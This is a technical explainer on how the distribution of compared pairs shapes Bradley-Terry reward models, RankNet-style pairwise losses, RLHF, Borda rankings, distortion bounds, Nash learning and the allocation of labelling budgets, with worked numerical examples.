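# How the choice of compared pairs shapes learned rankings and reward models

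## Pairwise losses, reward models and the distribution of pairs

A ranking model gives each item a numerical score and sorts the items by score. Search engines use ranking models to order web pages, and shops use them to order products. Developers of language models use a similar model, called a reward model, to score the responses that a language model writes to a prompt. People find it hard to score items directly and much easier to say which of two they prefer, so the usual training data is a list of pairs with the winner marked in each. A person or a program chooses which pairs go on the list. Sometimes that choice only makes the learned scores noisier, but in other cases it changes the order of the items or the distances between their scores.

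If a language model writes eight responses to one prompt and the budget pays for labels on only three of the 28 possible pairs, those three could be drawn at random. They could also pair responses that look best with ones that look worst, which produces labels nobody will dispute, or pair responses that look equally good, on the theory that a label is more informative when it is harder to predict. Three comparisons cannot rank all eight responses, because linking eight items takes at least seven. The reward model has to infer the rest from what it learned on other prompts, and in use it will score responses that nobody has compared with anything.

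### The Bradley-Terry model and the pairwise logistic loss

Most methods in this area rest on one assumption about how winners come about. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, each item has a score, and the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If item A has score a and item B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))) = σ(a − b)

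where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give σ(1), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give 0.73 as well, since only the difference counts.

To fit scores to data, the trainer uses the pairwise logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed winner. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the item with score 2 wins and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the item with score 1 wins. Minimising the average loss over all labelled pairs finds the scores that make the observed winners most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) works through the derivation line by line.

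The assumption is convenient, but human judgements need not satisfy it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one set of conditions under which it holds. Each annotator perceives a response's true value plus a personal bias and picks the response whose perceived value is larger, and the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution across annotators. If that distribution is Gaussian instead, the result is Thurstone's model, which has a slightly different curve.

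The model also constrains how the win probabilities of different pairs relate, because score differences add up. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A must beat C about 69% of the time. If raters on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce the true win probabilities. This is called misspecification.

### RankNet and its gradient

Search engineers were using the same loss by 2005. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) introduced RankNet, a neural network that scores a document for a query from a list of features describing both. The data came from a commercial search engine and covered 17,004 queries, with up to 1,000 returned documents per query and 569 features per document. Human raters had graded some of the documents for each query from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match). RankNet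 compares documents only within a query. It passes the difference between two documents' scores, a − b, through the logistic function and computes the cross-entropy against a target probability. When the target is 1, meaning that the first document should certainly rank higher, the cross-entropy is −log σ(a − b).

Burges and colleagues did not want to call this a Bradley-Terry model. They found the assumption of underlying strengths too restrictive, because no such strengths can make A beat B, B beat C and A beat C with certainty. That's true, but the loss is the same function with or without that assumption. With hard targets and a consistent ranking, the optimiser keeps pushing the scores apart without converging, so their final spacing depends as much on when training stopped as on the data.

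The gradient of the loss shows how one labelled pair moves the scores. Let d be the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is log(1 + e^(−d)). Its derivative with respect to the winner's score is −1/(1 + e^d), and with respect to the loser's score it is 1/(1 + e^d). Since 1/(1 + e^d) is the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by equal amounts, in proportion to that probability. For a weight inside the network, the chain rule multiplies this probability by the difference between the two scores' derivatives with respect to that weight.

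| Winner's score minus loser's | Probability given to the winner | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore barely changes it. At a gap of 5, the push is about a seventy-fifth of the push for a tie. A pair that the model orders incorrectly by a wide margin gets a push close to 1 but never above it, which limits the damage from a single bad label. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes the pushes as little arrows attached to the documents in a result list. LambdaRank, RankNet's successor, multiplies each push by how much swapping the two documents would change a ranking measure.

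Disagreement among labellers stops the scores from growing apart without limit. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 prefer the first. At a score gap of 1, those 73 labels each push the scores apart with a force of 0.27, and the other 27 each push them together with a force of 0.73. Both totals are about 19.7, so the gap stays at 1. This balance makes a gap of 1 correspond to a win rate of 73%.

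### Training a reward model and putting it to use

A reward model is essentially RankNet with a language model in place of the hand-built features. The developer adds a small linear layer to a pretrained language model. The model takes the prompt x and the response y together, and the layer turns its last internal state into a single score, r(x, y). Training uses the same pairwise logistic loss as RankNet. According to Lambert, most developers go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

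Preference datasets contain far fewer comparisons per item than the settings for which statisticians developed the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public chatbot arena that collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 labels. This is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, which takes on the order of N log N random comparisons. Reward models still work because they predict scores from features, so a label for one response also affects the scores of responses with similar features. The choice of pairs for one prompt therefore affects the scores on every other prompt.

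Developers then use the trained model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model itself (the "policy") so that its responses score higher on average. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT this way. The usual objective is

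average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from where it started, and τ sets the price of moving. Lambert reports that most implementations still carry this penalty as of 2026. Without it the policy can wander off to responses that the reward model overrates, which leads to over-optimization, the stage at which the reward score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

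Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, but the penalised objective also depends on the gaps between them. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to get the order right, so that any order-preserving transformation of the true reward would do. This is correct for best-of-n but not for the penalised objective. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, give the optimal policy's probability of a response as proportional to the starting probability times e^(r/τ). With τ = 1, a score gap of 1 between two responses multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by 2.7. Doubling the gap leaves the ranking unchanged but changes the policy, because the factor rises to 7.4.

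An error f(x) that depends only on the prompt is harmless in both uses, because it shifts every score for that prompt equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions related in this way imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy under the penalised objective. Pairs drawn within prompts therefore identify rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another, and a rule such as "discard everything below zero" depends on a zero point that the labels do not determine. Comparisons between responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues favour, would fix these constants relative to one another, but most preference datasets have none.

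### The pairs in the data and the pairs that matter

The pair distribution of a dataset is how often each pair of items is compared in it, whichever item wins. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call it the comparison distribution and prove that the training loss splits up neatly around it:

training loss = constant + average, over the pair distribution, of KL(true win probability ‖ model's win probability)

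The constant is the noise in the labels, which no scores can remove. The rest is a sum of misfits, one per pair, each weighted by how often that pair appears. If some set of scores reproduces every true win probability, all the misfits can be zero at once. The weights then don't affect the best fit on the pairs that the data covers, although they still affect how many labels it takes to find that fit. If no such scores exist, the fit has to accept more error on some pairs to get less on others, and the pair distribution determines the balance. A theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows more generally that when a Bradley-Terry model cannot capture the preferences, the best-fitting reward model depends on the distribution that the responses come from.

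Small choices alter these weights. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. Without this division, a prompt with nine responses would have counted six times as much as a prompt with four. RankNet has its own weighting because it trains on every pair of differently labelled documents within a query. A query with two relevant documents and eight irrelevant ones has 45 pairs, of which 16 enter the loss.

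Much of the time, people choose pairs in one of four ways. Random pairs are two items drawn from a pool without regard to quality. Hard-negative pairs match an item known to be good with a worse or irrelevant one that the current model scores highly. A/B pairs compare two systems' outputs on the same input. Best-of-several pairs are drawn from a handful of already scored responses, and typically match the top response with the bottom one or another of the rest.

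The loss doesn't depend on how the model will be used. The pairs it must order correctly in use, called the target pairs, can be very different from the pairs in the data. Pukdee and colleagues separate the two by measuring accuracy on a separate test distribution. They draw a prompt, draw two responses independently, and check whether the learned scores put them in the right order. In best-of-eight sampling, the model only has to score the best response above the other seven, so only 7 of the 28 pairs must be ordered correctly. In reinforcement learning, the target pairs include responses that the policy will write partway through training, which don't exist yet when the labels are collected.

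*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which a reward head is trained on top of a frozen Gemma 2 language model in batches of 50 labelled queries. The head then chooses among eight fresh responses that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to each held-out prompt, and two separate reward models judge its choices. The baselines are reward heads trained by other methods, one of them on randomly queried pairs. The paper reports the improvement over each baseline relative to that baseline's own gain over picking a response at random. This test is more demanding than counting correct orderings on leftover training pairs and closer to how people use reward models, but its results are only as reliable as the two judges.

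The effect of a mismatch on accuracy will vary, but Pukdee and colleagues give one example. They trained the same kind of reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested all four models on UltraFeedback pairs relabelled by a strong reward model. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for SHP, 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.0% for HH-RLHF. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the weak results of the last two partly to their emphasis on safety, whereas UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The datasets also differ in their prompts and labels, so the eight-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of pair choice, but it suggests that training on whatever comparisons are available can reduce accuracy.

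Anyone with a labelling budget therefore needs to name the target pairs before choosing between random pairs, hard negatives or another sampling method. With eight responses and three labels, the value of each label depends on that target. If the model is going to pick the best of eight, it will seldom need to compare two poor responses. That comparison may be the one worth labelling, however, if the model's job is to screen out harmful responses. Validating on a random tenth of the training pairs won't reveal that the wrong pairs were chosen, because the held-back pairs have the same distribution as the rest.

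## When the choice of pairs changes the ranking itself

For each pair of responses it covers, a preference dataset contains some wins for one response and some for the other. Pukdee and colleagues start from these frequencies and define the win probability in the data as

P(A beats B) = f(A over B) / (f(A over B) + f(B over A))

where f(A over B) is the share of the dataset made up of wins for A over B. Suppose a developer decides to compare A with B five times as often, without knowing which will win. Both frequencies go up fivefold, the factor cancels, and the win probability stays where it was. Now suppose the developer keeps every win for A and discards half the wins for B. Nothing cancels, and a true win rate of 60% becomes 75% (60 wins against 20).

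Changing how often a pair appears is label-independent, while discarding one side's wins is label-dependent. The effect on the ranking depends on this distinction and on whether the model can express scores that reproduce the true win probabilities, which gives three cases.

| Situation | What the choice of pairs changes | Do more labels remove the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| The Bradley-Terry model fits, the choice is label-independent, and the comparisons connect all items | The size of the error | Yes |
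| The model is misspecified | The compromise between pairs, and sometimes the order | No |
| The choice is label-dependent | The win probabilities in the data, and so the target itself | No |

A label-independent choice need not be random. A developer might pick pairs that the current reward model scores almost equally and send them to new raters. This choice is label-independent because the raters' verdicts played no part in it. It would be label-dependent if the developer had one judge model grade all the responses, then used those same grades both to pick the pairs and to decide the winners.

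### When only the error changes

The loss decomposition by Pukdee and colleagues implies that uneven coverage of the pairs doesn't change the best fit if the true win probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model can express the scores behind them.

Suppose three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raters compare only neighbours, and the higher-scoring one wins 73% of the time. Fitting those win rates gives a gap of 1 between each pair of neighbours. The total gap of 2 correctly predicts that the top response beats the bottom one 88% of the time, although nobody compared the two. Comparing one neighbouring pair nine times as often as the other leads to the same scores, but it takes more comparisons in total to estimate the less-compared gap precisely.

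The comparisons have to connect the items. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare items across the two pairs, adding 5 to the scores of both C and D doesn't change the fitted probabilities for the compared pairs, so the order of A and C is arbitrary. A reward model can sometimes rank items across the pairs using features they share, but how well this works depends on the features.

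### When no scores fit

The loss decomposition takes only a few lines to derive. Consider a pair that makes up a share w of the data. Its first member truly wins with probability p, and the model predicts q. The pair contributes

w × [−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

to the average loss. Adding and subtracting p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) inside the brackets splits this into two parts:

w × [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)] + w × [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

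The first part doesn't contain q, so it belongs to the constant in the decomposition. The second is w times the KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities. Summing both parts over all pairs gives the whole loss. When the model is misspecified, the best fit is a compromise between pairs, weighted by the pair distribution.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 items, whose true scores lay between −1 and 1. They built one set of win probabilities that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, then perturbed it so that no scores could reproduce it but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the exact set and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the perturbed set. The average error in the win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the exact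 set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the perturbed one. More data brought the scores closer to the predicted best fit, but some error in the perturbed set's win probabilities would remain with any amount of data. Because the best-fitting scores were held fixed by design, the experiment doesn't show them changing with the choice of pairs, but a small example does.

### A worked example with three responses

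Half of the annotators rank three responses a, b, c. Another 40% rank them b, c, a, and the remaining 10% rank them a, c, b. So a beats b 60% of the time, a beats c 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time. A majority prefers a to both of the others and b to c, so there is no cycle. But no scores fit all three win rates, because a 60% win rate for a over b and a 90% win rate for b over c would require a to beat c about 93% of the time.

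If the data contain the three pairs equally often, b ranks first, and the fitted chance that a beats b is about 0.46. Sampling {a, b} more often moves a up.

| How often {a, b} appears, relative to each other pair | Fitted chance that a beats b | a beats c | b beats c | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.76 | b |
| 1.5 times | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | a and b tie |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.73 | a |
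| 10 times | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.72 | a |
| True win rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | |

We can find the threshold by giving a and b the same score and checking which way a's score would move to fit the data better. With equal scores, the model predicts that a beats b 50% of the time. It also has to give a and b the same chance against c, and the best single value for true rates of 60% and 90% is 75%. Suppose {a, b} appears w times as often as each other pair. Comparisons with b push a's score up by w × (0.60 − 0.50), or 0.1w, because a wins more of them than the model predicts. Comparisons with c push it down by 0.75 − 0.60, or 0.15. Because the loss is convex in the scores, the best fit puts a above b if the upward push is larger and below b if the downward push is larger, so a ranks first exactly when w is above 1.5.

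The annotators' preferences are the same in every row of the table, and nobody looked at a label before choosing a pair. As {a, b} gets more weight, its fitted probability approaches the true value, while the error on each of the other two pairs grows from 14 to 18 percentage points. Which row is best depends on the target pairs. If the reward model will mostly choose between a and b, a should come first, because 60% of annotators prefer it to b. If the model will compare each response with a random alternative, b should come first, because it wins more often on average.

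In the first row, a's fitted win rate, averaged over its two opponents, is (0.46 + 0.74)/2, or 0.60, which equals its true average. For b, both averages are 0.65. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that the fitted and true averages always match when both members of each pair come from the same distribution and every response has its own free score. The fit can still get individual match-ups wrong.

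The same paper's theorem that a misspecified reward model always depends on the sampling distribution follows almost immediately. Suppose the fitted scores understate how often y beats some response z. Errors against other opponents must offset this, since y's average win rate is correct. If z becomes more common and everything else rarer, the understated match-up counts for more in y's average, the errors no longer cancel, and the old scores are no longer the best fit. Such a change is possible whenever even one pair is misfitted. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the policy trained on such rewards inherits this dependence. Researchers have observed cyclic preferences in human judgements, which no single set of scores can fit.

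### The link to Borda scores

The matching of averages also explains the order in which the fitted scores fall. The Borda score of a response is its average chance of beating an opponent drawn from a stated distribution. At the best fit,

Borda score of y = average over opponents z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side increases with r(y), and it is the same function for every response because every response is compared against the same distribution of opponents. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score. In the example with equal sampling, the Borda scores are 0.65 for b, 0.60 for a and 0.25 for c.

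In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. They credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with restating it for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Suppose a language model writes a and b each k times as often as c, and the developer pairs its responses at random. The pair {a, b} then appears k times as often as {a, c} or {b, c}, and the Borda scores imply that the fitted order flips when k exceeds 1.5. How often the model writes each response can therefore determine which one ranks first, and adding near-duplicates of c to the pool would push the ranking back towards b.

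The link needs three conditions, and real pipelines often break them.

*Independent draws from one distribution.* Suppose the data hold 100 comparisons of a with b, 1,000 of b with c and 20 of a with c. At the true win rates, b wins 85% of its comparisons and a wins 60%, so b ranks first by win rate. The fitted scores instead rank a first, with a 54% chance of beating b. This is sensible, because most of b's wins came against c, a weak opponent, and the model adjusts for opponent strength.

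A reward model that scores responses from shared features can make much worse mistakes than one that fits a separate score to each response. Suppose the only shared feature is length, and every rater ranks four answers in the same order: 1,000 words, then 100, then 200, then 10. If all pairs are equally common, the best fit rewards length, so it ranks the 200-word answer above the 100-word one, which every rater preferred. If that pair appeared more than about 30 times as often as each of the others, the best fit would penalise length and get all the other pairs wrong. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues that such violations of a unanimous preference are possible under a broad class of losses when the reward is linear in fixed features. They can't happen when each response has its own free score.

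The theorem describes the best fit to the true win probabilities, so it needs enough labels to estimate them well. Labels in a typical preference dataset are so sparse that noise alone can make the fitted order differ from the Borda order.

The ranking can also depend on how the developer records disagreement. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace the split of votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In the example, this would turn 60%, 60% and 90% into three certain wins. The labels would then agree with the order a, b, c, so a would come first under any mix of the three pairs. However, the data would no longer limit the gaps between scores, and a narrow majority would look the same as a near-unanimous one.

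A Borda order isn't obviously bad. It favours responses that do reasonably well against everything, though Halpern and colleagues describe the usual complaint that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda winner can lose head-to-head to another option, as b loses to a. It also suggests that contributors who understand the rule could manipulate the result by choosing which comparisons to provide. In the example, they could do this while labelling every pair honestly.

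### How much average utility can be lost

Ranking b above a does little harm if annotators who prefer a like b nearly as much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how large this harm can be in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their setup, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, preferring y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If users choose a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons, β is log 99, or about 4.6.

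The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over user populations and with unlimited comparisons. If the policy must stay within some KL divergence of its starting point, the best achievable utility is calculated under the same limit. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the average utility that was possible.

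Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a small minority values one response at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and the others at some tiny amount. The group sizes can be set so that every comparison splits evenly. No method that sees one comparison per user can then identify the minority's favourite, even though its average utility is far higher than that of the others. Gölz and colleagues show that every such method has a distortion of at least

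(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.34 at β = 4.6. For a reward model trained on independently drawn pairs, with no limit on how far the policy may move, their formulas put the distortion at that β between about 3.1 and 5.5. The results also cover Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy without a separate reward model and is equivalent in this setting.

The loss can be far larger once the policy has to stay close to its starting point. The proof uses three responses, here called P, Q and R. These are the numbers at β = 4.6:

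| Response | Utility to a minority of 9% | Utility to the other 91% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |

P beats R 7% of the time, and Q, thanks to its enthusiastic minority, beats R 10% of the time. These results imply that P should beat Q only 40% of the time, but in direct comparisons P wins 66% of the time.

Now let R be about 99 times as common in the comparison data as P or Q (the general construction uses a factor of about e^β). Nearly every comparison involving P or Q is then against R, and P and Q are rarely compared with each other. The fitted scores match the common comparisons but get the rare one backwards, placing Q above P. With these utilities, the reversal starts when R is about 11 times as common as each of the others.

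The mistake does harm only if the policy cannot learn to write R, which scores highest and is also the best response. Suppose the starting policy almost never writes R and splits the rest of its probability evenly between P and Q. Moving much probability to R would use far more KL divergence than the limit allows, while moving it between P and Q uses little. Training therefore moves the policy to Q, and users get an average utility of 0.09 when they could have had 0.20.

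A factor of two is modest, but the ratio grows exponentially with β. At β = 10, the same construction makes P worth about 220 times as much as Q, but users would have to choose their worst response over their best only once in about 22,000 comparisons. At a more ordinary error rate of 1%, shrinking the minority to 3.4% raises the ratio to about six, provided that R is common enough.

If the two members of a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit at any β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a long chain of responses and three equally large groups of users. At each step in the chain, the group that liked the previous response most loses all its utility, and each of the other two groups gains slightly less than half of that amount. Because two of the three groups gain, the new response wins more than half of its comparisons with the previous one, even though average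 utility falls. With β = 5, the second response beats the first 51% of the time, while average utility drops from 0.333 to 0.325. By the seventh response the average is 0.21, and it approaches zero as the chain gets longer.

If the data consist almost entirely of comparisons between neighbours in the chain, the fitted scores rise from the first response to the last, and the policy ends up producing the last response, which is the worst. Comparing distant responses would expose the problem, but any procedure that concentrates on closely matched pairs, including the adaptive sampling used by some chatbot leaderboards, tends to leave those comparisons out.

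These results describe worst cases, in which the users' tastes, the pair distribution and sometimes the starting policy are chosen together to do the most damage. They don't show how often real preference data come close. The proofs also assume unlimited labels and scores that can vary freely for each response. The P, Q, R construction depends on a large mismatch between the responses that raters compared and those that the starting policy writes. That mismatch disappears if the developer samples the pairs from the starting policy. This important case remains open, and Gölz and colleagues know only that the distortion can still grow roughly in proportion to β.

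The proofs show that honest comparisons, however many, don't guarantee a reward model that is roughly right for the average user without some assumption about which pairs were compared. Judging by the construction, the first assumption to check is probably that raters have directly compared the responses the policy will have to choose between.

### Nash learning as an alternative

The compromise arises because a reward model has to give each response a single number. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* instead proposes a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. Each pair can have its own probability, so fitting one pair well doesn't require fitting another badly. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the output is the share of people who prefer the first response, however often the pair appeared in the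 data.

The developer then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a policy and the preference model decides the winner. In the a, b, c example, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to answer a every time, whatever the mix of pairs. In the P, Q, R construction, it is to answer P almost every time, because R is unavailable and most choices between P and Q favour P.

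Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, which is about 2.34 at β = 4.6. This holds for any starting policy, any KL limit and any pair distribution that includes every pair. For Nash learning, choosing pairs independently of their labels therefore affects only the error.

That error can still be large. The guarantee for finite data weakens with the square of the rarest response's frequency, so if that response becomes half as common, the same guarantee requires about four times as many labels. If the data contain few comparisons of P and Q, a preference model's prediction for that pair is unreliable, much as a reward model's would be. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges that the learned model may depend on the data distribution when data are limited. Choosing pairs in a way that depends on their labels also distorts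 a preference model as directly as it distorts a reward model, because both learn the win probabilities in the data.

The experimental evidence is thin. In a summarisation test with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge, the best variant of Nash learning beat a policy trained on a reward model 60% of the time, and the worst only 15%. The researchers say they did not set out to show that either method is better, and that a fair comparison would have to account for the quality of the learned models. The theoretical guarantee also covers only the average user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies whether it can hold for many overlapping groups of users at once. Training a separate policy for each combination of K groups could require up to 2^K policies, each trained on only a fragment of the data.

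### When the labels decide which pairs enter the data

Discarding half of B's wins raised A's win rate from 60% to 75% and widened the score gap between A and B from 0.41 to 1.10, an increase of log 2. In general, if a pipeline keeps A's wins at rate k and B's wins at rate m, the log-odds shift by log(k/m). More data from the same pipeline only makes the estimate of the shifted value more precise, and held-out data from that pipeline will have the same shift.

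The effect is clearest when the developer produces winners and losers separately. A strong language model might write all the responses marked as winners and a weak one all the losers, with nobody comparing the two. Let p₊(y) be the probability that the source of winners produces response y, and p₋(y) the same for the source of losers. If the two draws are independent given the prompt, then f(A over B) is proportional to p₊(A) × p₋(B), and the odds of A beating B in the data are

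p₊(A) p₋(B) / (p₊(B) p₋(A)) = [p₊(A)/p₋(A)] / [p₊(B)/p₋(B)]

Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into a difference between two scores, each of the form

r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y))

Pukdee and colleagues prove this. The Bradley-Terry model fits such data perfectly, so it is not misspecified. But its scores measure how much more typical a response is of the winning source than of the losing one, so they reflect human preferences only to the extent that the two sources do.

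Suppose the two models write three kinds of response at these rates:

| Kind of response | Share of the strong model's responses | Share of the weak model's responses | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent but unusual | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Polished but average | 78% | 39% | 0.69 |
| Poor | 20% | 59% | −1.08 |

The reward model learns to score polished, average responses above excellent ones, even if every human rater would choose the excellent ones. The strong model is better overall because it writes far fewer poor responses, but it is no more likely than the weak model to write an excellent one. Best-of-n sampling with this reward model would choose a polished response over an excellent one whenever the samples included both.

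The theorem also holds in reverse, so any set of Bradley-Terry win probabilities can come from independent draws of this kind. A developer can use this to get a target score r by drawing losers from any distribution that covers all the responses, and winners from the same distribution reweighted in proportion to e^r. Changing the loser distribution then does not change the target, as long as the winner distribution is reweighted from it in the same way.

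If the developer changes the losers but not the winners, the target changes. When a response becomes twice as common among the losers, its score drops by log 2, or 0.69, relative to a response whose frequency stays the same. In the table, raising the share of polished responses among the losers from 39% to 78%, at the expense of poor ones, would lower the score of polished responses to 0, level with excellent ones, even though the quality of the polished responses would be the same as before.

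All of this depends on the winner and loser being independent. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a developer who makes each winner by editing the loser. The two then share most of their text, so the Bradley-Terry model may both be misspecified and have a different target. Picking the best and worst from the same handful of responses can also break independence, because a strong batch raises the quality of both. There are standard tests for conditional independence, such as Fisher's z-test and kernel-based tests, but Pukdee and colleagues warn that checking the condition on high-dimensional preference data may be difficult.

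## Spreading a labelling budget over pairs

If fresh raters label every pair and some set of scores fits their win probabilities, the choice of pairs affects only the size of the error, but the effect can be large. With 11 items and 1,000 labels, one way of spreading the labels gives every score difference a standard error of 0.20, while another leaves some differences at 0.63.

### What one label reveals

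The slope of the pairwise logistic loss determines how strongly a label changes the scores. The loss's curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better item wins. This curvature is the label's Fisher information about the gap between the two items' scores, and it measures how sharply the label distinguishes one value of the gap from nearby values. Fisher information adds up over independent labels, and with enough labels the variance of the estimated gap is about 1 divided by the total.

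| True gap | Chance that the better item wins | Information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | about 240 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | about 3,800 |

At a gap of 5, nearly every label goes the same way, as it would at a gap of 6 or 7. About half the time, 100 such labels will include no upsets, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite. Sun and colleagues' error bound for neural reward models shows the same problem. In their bound, the error in a score gap is the error in the win probability p divided by roughly p(1 − p), so half a percentage point of error in the probability shifts the gap by 0.02 at a tie but by about 0.75 at a gap of 5. They conclude that raters should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

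If only the order matters, close pairs seem less worth labelling. A pair with a true gap of d needs about 4/(d²p(1 − p)) labels for its estimated gap to be two standard errors from zero. That is 1,600 labels for a gap of 0.1, 20 for a gap of 1 and 10 for a gap of 2.4. A label on a near-tie gives the most information about the size of the gap, but establishing which item is better takes a great many labels. Getting the order wrong also does little harm if the two items are almost equally good.

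### Comparison graphs and electrical resistance

When a dataset covers many items, the estimate of each gap also draws on indirect evidence. The comparisons can be modelled as an electrical network in which each item is a point and each compared pair is a resistor whose conductance is the number of labels times p(1 − p). The variance of the estimated difference between two items equals the effective resistance between their points. Resistances add along a path because errors accumulate from one gap to the next. When separate paths connect the same two items, each path supplies its own estimate of the difference, so their conductances add.

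When 11 items are nearly equal in quality, each label carries information of 0.25. If raters spend 1,000 labels comparing only neighbours in a chain, each of the ten pairs gets 100 labels, which gives it a conductance of 25 and a resistance of 0.04. The ends of the chain are ten resistors apart, so the estimated difference in their quality has a variance of 0.4 and a standard error of 0.63. If raters instead compare every item with one hub item, any two of the other items are two resistors apart, so the variance is 0.08 and the standard error is 0.28.

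If raters compare all 55 pairs equally often, each pair gets about 18 labels and a conductance of 4.55. Between any two items there is one direct path and nine detours through a third item. Each detour is two resistors in series, so it has half the conductance of the direct path. The nine intermediate items are all at the same voltage by symmetry, so no current flows between them. The total conductance is therefore 4.55 + 9 × 2.27 = 25, which gives a variance of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.20.

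| Pairs compared | Labels per pair | Standard error for a compared pair | Largest standard error for any pair | Fiedler value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 pairs | 18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| One hub with each other item | 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.100 |
| Neighbours in a ring | 91 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.029 |
| Neighbours in a chain | 100 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.008 |

The third column is the same in every row because, by Foster's theorem, the average variance over the compared pairs, weighted by their labels, depends only on the number of items and the total information. Here that average is always 10/250, or 0.04. A developer who tests the fitted scores on more labels for the same pairs will therefore find all four designs about equally accurate. The differences appear only on pairs that nobody compared. Adding a direct comparison between the two ends of the chain turns it into the ring. This comparison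 takes 9% of the labels and cuts the largest standard error almost in half.

Comparing all pairs equally often works less well when the items differ widely in quality. If neighbours in the chain are one point apart, the two ends differ by 10 points, and comparing them directly gives almost no information. The standard error of the estimated difference between the ends is then about 0.71 for the chain and 0.72 for all pairs. Comparing only items one or two places apart reduces it to 0.59.

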